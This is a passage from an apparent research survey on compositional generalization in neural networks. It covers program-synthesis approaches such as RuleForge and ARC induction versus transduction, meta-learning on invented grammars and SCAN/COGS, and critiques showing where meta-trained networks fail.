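Researchers can test programs by running them, and *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses such tests as rewards. Its rules describe pictures of simple shapes, for example "there are more outlined objects than filled ones". The model receives a rule in words and writes a program that constructs six scenes that follow the rule and six that break it. Another program checks the scenes. The held-out tests combine two rules that appeared in training but never together.

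The researchers fine-tuned UniLIP-3B, a model that handles text and images, on reference programs and then trained it with GRPO. They also tested GPT-6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, without any training on the task but with full documentation of the drawing functions in its prompt. The scores are in percent, and a program that doesn't run scores 0 for its scenes:

| Model | Familiar rules: programs that run | Correct scenes | New combinations: programs that run | Correct scenes |
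|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLIP-3B after SFT | 74.9 | 60.4 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| UniLIP-3B after SFT and GRPO | 87.4 | 71.0 | 54.2 | 38.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 94.7 | 85.4 | 91.7 | 83.4 |

The gain from GRPO on new combinations comes almost entirely from more programs running. Among those that ran, the share of correct scenes was 70% after SFT and 71% after GRPO. Those scores are modest, because a program that broke the rule in all twelve scenes would still get the six rule-breaking ones right and score 50%. The test also had only 24 new combinations, and the number of programs that ran rose from 8 after SFT to 13 after GRPO. Xu, Wang and Zheng trained each model once and don't report what more SFT would have done.

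GPT-6-Sol did nearly as well on the new combinations as on the rules familiar to the small model. Both sets were equally new to GPT-6-Sol, since it had trained on neither, but its score suggests that the small model's steep drop is not due to a limit of writing programs.

Working out the rule was harder than programming it. In a further test on 1,000 problems with new combinations, UniLIP saw six pictures that followed a rule and six that broke it. It got 50.1% of scenes right when the correct rule was in its prompt, but only 21.2% when it had to state the rule itself first. Recognizing a rule was also much easier than stating it. GPT-6-Sol picked the right description of a new combination from a list 84% of the time, but wrote a correct one only 5% of the time, as graded by a small language model.

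### Predicting programs or outputs

*RuleForge* doesn't test whether a model would do better by producing the scenes directly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) made a direct comparison of this kind in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They used ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few coloured input grids with their outputs and ask for the output of a new input. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model to write a Python function that turns inputs into outputs and another to write the output grid, using the same artificial puzzles for both.

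The program-writing model could check its work. It sampled thousands of functions and kept those that reproduced the example outputs. These are the shares of 400 puzzles that the models solved with two answers each:

| Training puzzles | Programs | Outputs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
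| 400,000 from mixed sources | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |

(In the last row, the output model also trained briefly on each test puzzle's examples, and it had some extra training data. Without additional methods at test time, it scored 29.1%.)

Neither target was clearly better overall. The two models mostly solved different puzzles, even when the researchers retrained them from different random starting points. The combined system used a program if one fitted the examples and otherwise predicted the output. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, likewise found that the best entries using a single approach scored around 40% and that the top entries combined the two.

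The scores are two years old, but the comparison is still useful because both models started from the same network and were trained on the same puzzles. With unlimited training data, the two should in principle converge on the same answers, so the difference must come from which solutions are easier to learn from each kind of target.

Li, Hu and colleagues conclude that programs are better for precise calculation and for combining several concepts. Their evidence on combining concepts is indirect. The output model did especially well on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each involve a single concept, and the researchers suggest that programs lose their advantage when there are no concepts to combine. They didn't hold out particular combinations of concepts to test the claim directly.

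### Rules that are hard to write down

On ConceptARC, programs did best at tasks such as counting, while direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. A person can judge this at a glance but would struggle to write a function that works for every irregular shape. Ordinary language is similarly hard to capture in a program. A program for "twice" is easy to write for SCAN, but it would give the wrong meaning for "think twice", one of the exceptions Weissweiler and colleagues point to.

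A program can also fit all the examples and still be wrong. About 9% of the programs that passed the check in Li, Hu and colleagues' experiment were wrong. Ma and Anand tried to avoid this problem by choosing grids that ruled out shorter explanations.

Finding a program also takes many attempts. When the researchers sampled only a few hundred programs per puzzle, the program model solved 14% of the 400 puzzles, compared with 32% for a reduced version of the output model. Unfamiliar tasks are also difficult. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) cites a finding by Li and Ellis that fine-tuning helps models write programs from examples as long as the training and test tasks overlap.

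The program can be in a language that people can't read. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a model that develops its own symbols for operations and searches for a sequence of them that works for each new task. One symbol came to mean a shift of one place to the left and another a shift of two places, and the model combined them to make larger shifts. It scored 99% on shifts larger than those in training, 91% on new combinations of operations, and 100% on simple operations after training only on complex ones. The comparison models scored at most 18% on these tests, although they were nearly perfect on tasks like those in training. The models differ in design as well as in whether they use programs, and the tasks are much simpler than ordinary language.

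## Learning to infer rules from many small grammars

Unlike Theorem-SFT, which puts rules into the target outputs, meta-learning for compositionality never states the rules. It changes them from one training task to the next, so the model has to infer the current ones from a few demonstrations. A list of stored fragments can fit a fixed training set as well as a rule does, but it stops working when the meaning of "jump" changes with each task.

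### One episode

Training consists of many small tasks, which researchers call episodes. Each episode has its own invented language, some study examples and some queries. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used episodes much like this one:

| Study example | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| zup | YELLOW |
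| lug fep | BLUE BLUE BLUE |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

Here "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the colour on its left on both sides of the colour on its right, and "kiki" swaps whatever stands on its two sides. "Zup" occurs only by itself, and the queries use it in combinations:

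- "zup fep" → YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW
- "zup blicket lug" → YELLOW BLUE YELLOW
- "zup fep kiki lug" → BLUE YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW

In the next episode, "fep" might mean BLUE and "dax" might be the word that repeats things. A network that had memorized the outputs above would get that episode wrong.

The network reads the query and all the study examples as a single input. Training adjusts its weights, but at test time the weights stay fixed and the network has only the study examples to go on. If S stands for the study examples, x for the query and y for the correct output, training minimizes the average over many episodes of

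$$L = -\log p(y \mid x, S)$$

This is the SFT loss with study examples added to the input, and the network is still trained token by token. Because the method changes the training examples but not the loss, it tests the view that the examples cause poor compositional generalization.

Russin and colleagues describe two kinds of learning here, a slow one that adjusts the weights and a fast one that happens as the network reads an episode. "Zup fep" is a new combination for the fast learning, even though the slow learning has already trained the network on episodes of the same type. Most of the dispute about the method concerns how much credit the network deserves for handling new combinations in familiar types of episode.

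### Shuffled verbs in SCAN

Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, applied the idea to SCAN with a small recurrent network that kept the study examples in an external memory. Each training episode randomly shuffled the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk" and "look", so "jump twice" might mean WALK WALK. Training never used the ordinary assignment of all four. At test time, the memory held only the four verbs with their ordinary meanings, and the network had to carry out the longer commands with "jump". It got 99.95% right, while the same network without the memory got 0.03% after ordinary training.

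This test was easier than the original "jump" split because the training episodes drew on all of SCAN's commands. Five of Lake's 23 assignments leave "jump" with its usual meaning and shuffle only the other verbs, so training could include "jump twice" → JUMP JUMP. In a second experiment, Lake added 20 verbs and 20 actions and never paired "jump" with JUMP in training, and the network still scored 98.71%. Ordinary training with the larger vocabulary reached only 12.26%, so the extra verbs alone were not enough.

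The larger vocabulary also made it unnecessary to train the network to reproduce the outputs of the study examples. Without that training, the network averaged only 5.43% with four verbs but 99.48% with 24, presumably because there were then too many possible meanings for it to do well without using its memory.

Longer outputs remained a problem. Lake trained the network to answer longer queries after studying short examples. It then scored 16.64% on SCAN's length split, compared with 7.71% after ordinary training.

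### People and a small Transformer

For their 2023 paper, Lake and Baroni replaced the special memory with an ordinary Transformer of about 1.4 million parameters. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with a random grammar of four colour words and three function words. They never used the test's rules for "fep", "blicket" and "kiki" together in training. They also gave the test to 25 people, who saw 14 study examples and answered ten queries.

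People gave the correct output 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the network when it sampled its answers. On outputs longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right. A Transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got nothing right in any of ten runs.

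The close match with people is partly a product of the design. Lake and Baroni replaced 20% of the correct targets with the kinds of mistakes people make, and they chose that share to fit human accuracy. The network's 82.4% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it works as people do. One of these mistakes, translating each word into a single colour even when the word is "fep", which is not a colour, made up 56.3% of the network's errors but only 24.4% of people's. The perfect score is better evidence of what the method can teach, though it comes from the most systematic run and a single set of rules.

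The researchers also tested the method on SCAN and COGS, this time without any human-like mistakes. These are the scores in percent:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87 | 99.96 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00 | 99.94 |
| COGS, 18 lexical kinds | 93.92 | 99.13 |

The meta-trained network scored 0 on SCAN's length split and on the three structural kinds in COGS. Its average over all 21 kinds in COGS would therefore be about 85%.

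The network's failures reflect which meanings were shuffled in training. In SCAN, the verbs and directions changed meaning between episodes, but "twice", "and" and "after" did not. In COGS, nouns swapped meanings with nouns, names with names, and certain verbs with verbs. The network therefore practised putting new words into old structures, and it handled new words well but failed on new structures. A person had also decided in advance which words were interchangeable.

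### Moving shapes on a grid

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, applied the method to pictures. Each puzzle shows one or two coloured objects on a ten-by-ten grid, and one of them changes. It can move, rotate, flip, grow or change colour, depending on three clues. For example, in one episode:

- L-shaped objects move down one cell.
- Green objects flip horizontally.
- Objects that share the grid with a grey diagonal object grow upwards.

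The 12 study examples show each clue alone and each pair of clues. The query has all three clues, such as a green L-shaped object that shares the grid with the grey object. The model must draw the result of all three changes. The test used sets of three changes that had never occurred together in a training query.

The researchers trained a 5.7-million-parameter Transformer on 82,908 episodes and compared it with much larger models. In an easier version of the task, the study examples already showed all three changes together. These are the exact-match scores in percent:

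| Model | All three changes shown | Only single changes and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08 | 2.66 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 64.04 | 0.53 |
| 8B model specialized in such puzzles | 95.71 | 0.70 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the test's study examples | – | 78.20 |
| Meta-trained Transformer, 5.7M | 99.92 | 78.26 |

On four different divisions of the data, the small model averaged 86.73% on the harder task.

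The small model was trained on tens of thousands of these puzzles, while the first three models were trained on none. Those three also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer general models have since been released, so the gap is weak evidence of what general models can do now.

The specialized model is a more useful comparison. Its score rose from 0.70% to 78.20% after further fine-tuning on the study examples, which contain only single changes and pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on simpler combinations was as effective as meta-learning here, at least for a model already trained extensively on similar puzzles.

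The small model also relied most on the pairs. Removing them from the study examples lowered its average from 86.73% to 21.01%, with large differences between the four divisions. Removing the single changes lowered it only to 75.27%. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that going from pairs to three changes is easier than combining three single changes at once.

### Familiar grammars and inconsistent answers

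Critics have focused on the 2023 network. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the 200 grammars used to validate it with the 100,000 in its training data. They found that 179 of the 200 use a set of function rules that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word has which meaning. A high score on these grammars could therefore mean that the network reuses a set of rules from training and infers only what each word means.

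The network also made errors that someone who knew the rules would be unlikely to make. In one episode, one word means "twice" and another means "thrice", and the only study example with the first word also contains the second. The network kept confusing the two and got 41% of the queries right. In another episode, it usually grouped the words of a query in one way but changed the grouping for certain colour words, although the grammar treats all colour words alike.

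Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues repeated the "twice" and "thrice" episode for *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (November 2026). A released version of the network that had trained without deliberate mistakes did about as badly as the one that had learned from them. Training on such mistakes can be expected to cause some errors, but it doesn't seem to explain the poor result.

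### Both parts right and the whole wrong

Willkomm and colleagues also trained their own copy of the Transformer, which got 95.2% of the validation queries right. They then varied one property of the task at a time. As queries grew from two words to eight, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, although training had included all these lengths. With nine words, one more than the longest training queries, it fell to 16.3%.

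Next the researchers changed the rules. In training, a function word always came directly after its first argument, as in "lug fep". When they moved the function word, gave it three arguments or had it ignore one of its arguments, accuracy was between 13% and 45%, even though the study examples demonstrated the new rule. In some of these conditions the network couldn't reproduce the study examples either, so not all of the failures were failures to generalize. But when they paired a familiar kind of left-hand side with a familiar kind of output pattern, and the pairing had never appeared in training, accuracy was 95%, almost the same as for pairings from training.

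The most telling test stays within the lengths and kinds of rule that the network had practised. It uses two function words, one that reverses the order of its two sides and one that keeps it. Let "kiki" be the word that reverses and "tufa" the word that keeps the order, with the colours as before. The query "dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup" then works out like this:

- "wif tufa lug" → GREEN BLUE
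- That result, "kiki", "zup" → YELLOW GREEN BLUE
- "dax", "kiki", that result → YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED

The study examples showed both words separately and together, and the researchers checked by computer that they allowed only one answer to each query. These are the Transformer's results in percent:

| Query | Both parts right, asked separately | Whole query right |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse, keep, reverse | 98.8 | 0 |
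| Keep, reverse, keep | 100 | 2.6 |

For the first part, the network received the inner expression, here "wif tufa lug kiki zup". For the second, it received the outer step with the correct inner result filled in, as in "dax kiki zup wif lug". It could do each part separately but not both in one go.

The network correctly answered every query of the same length that used three reversals, so length doesn't explain the failure. About 80% of its answers to "reverse, keep, reverse" were what three reversals would give (YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED in the example). It apparently repeated a single rule. The released version without deliberate mistakes failed in the same way.

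This is strong evidence against the claim that the network applies whatever rules the study examples show. It is less clear that meta-learning itself is at fault. About three quarters of the training queries used at most one function word, so chains of three were rare. He and colleagues' analysis of sequences predicts poor performance in situations that training rarely covers. The network also had to answer without writing down the inner result, and that result was all it needed to succeed. Training on more chains, or letting the network write intermediate steps, would show which of these matters. Willkomm and colleagues expect practice on such chains to add only one more familiar structure, but they leave testing wider training to later work.

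### A guarantee or a matter of practice

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, also found that the network struggled with rules only slightly outside its training, such as a word that repeats a colour nine times when the training grammars only had words that repeat it up to eight times. They say the method depends more on the details of its training data than older kinds of meta-learning, where the network keeps adjusting its weights on each new task.

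Their other objection would apply even to a network with perfect scores. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why a network couldn't have learned "John loves the girl" without "the girl loves John", and nothing in this network's design would provide one. This is an objection to the network as a theory of the mind. It matters less to someone who wants a model that handles new combinations reliably and needs to know how far the practised range extends.

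Lake and Baroni had already accepted part of the criticism. They wrote that the method works only if a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that it won't by itself enable a standard network to handle unfamiliar kinds of episode. This limitation explains the failures on longer queries and new kinds of rule, but not the failure on chains of two familiar rules.

Defenders reply that human compositional skill may have similar origins and limits. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) argues that conventional training neither rewards a network for combining parts in new ways nor lets it practise doing so. People have had both the incentive and the practice. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and mathematics and programming take years of schooling. Russin and colleagues suggest that people,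 too, may generalize only in areas for which evolution or experience has prepared them. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, meta-trained networks also resembled people in learning better from examples grouped in blocks than from mixed ones.

People got about one answer in five wrong in the 2023 experiment. But they had never practised on thousands of invented grammars, and Lake and Baroni acknowledge that such training is not a realistic account of childhood. Nobody yet knows how people would do on the chains that the network got wrong. If they also got both parts right but the whole wrong, that would support the defenders. However, people working with pen and paper seem unlikely to fail that way almost every time.

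### Larger pretrained models

The networks in these experiments are thousands of times smaller than current language models and were trained only on their puzzles. Lake and Baroni proposed that a large language model could alternate between ordinary next-word prediction and episodes that introduce new words, but they did not try it.

Pretraining may already teach models some of this skill. A text often introduces a new name, term or function and then uses it, so predicting the next word sometimes requires a model to learn from what it has just read. Russin and colleagues therefore regard pretraining as a kind of meta-learning that nobody had to design. Their main evidence, now old, is that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on a compositional split of SCAN with a few examples in its prompt, but 99.7% with prompts that broke the commands into simpler ones. The model evidently had most of the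 skill and needed help to use it, though its pretraining text may also have included SCAN.

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) brings meta-learning closer to ordinary language. Its method, Minnow, shows a model a few sentences that use an unfamiliar word and trains it to write another sentence with that word. Minnow can train a model from scratch or fine-tune a pretrained one. The model practices using new words, which is the part of the problem that meta-learning already handled well in SCAN and COGS.

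The closest test of meta-learning on a larger model may be Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban puzzles that renamed the moves in every example, though they don't use that term. As in SCAN and COGS, changing the words taught the model to read new meanings from its input but did not help with harder structures. A chain of thought helped more with those, but none of the meta-learning experiments on invented grammars let the model use one.
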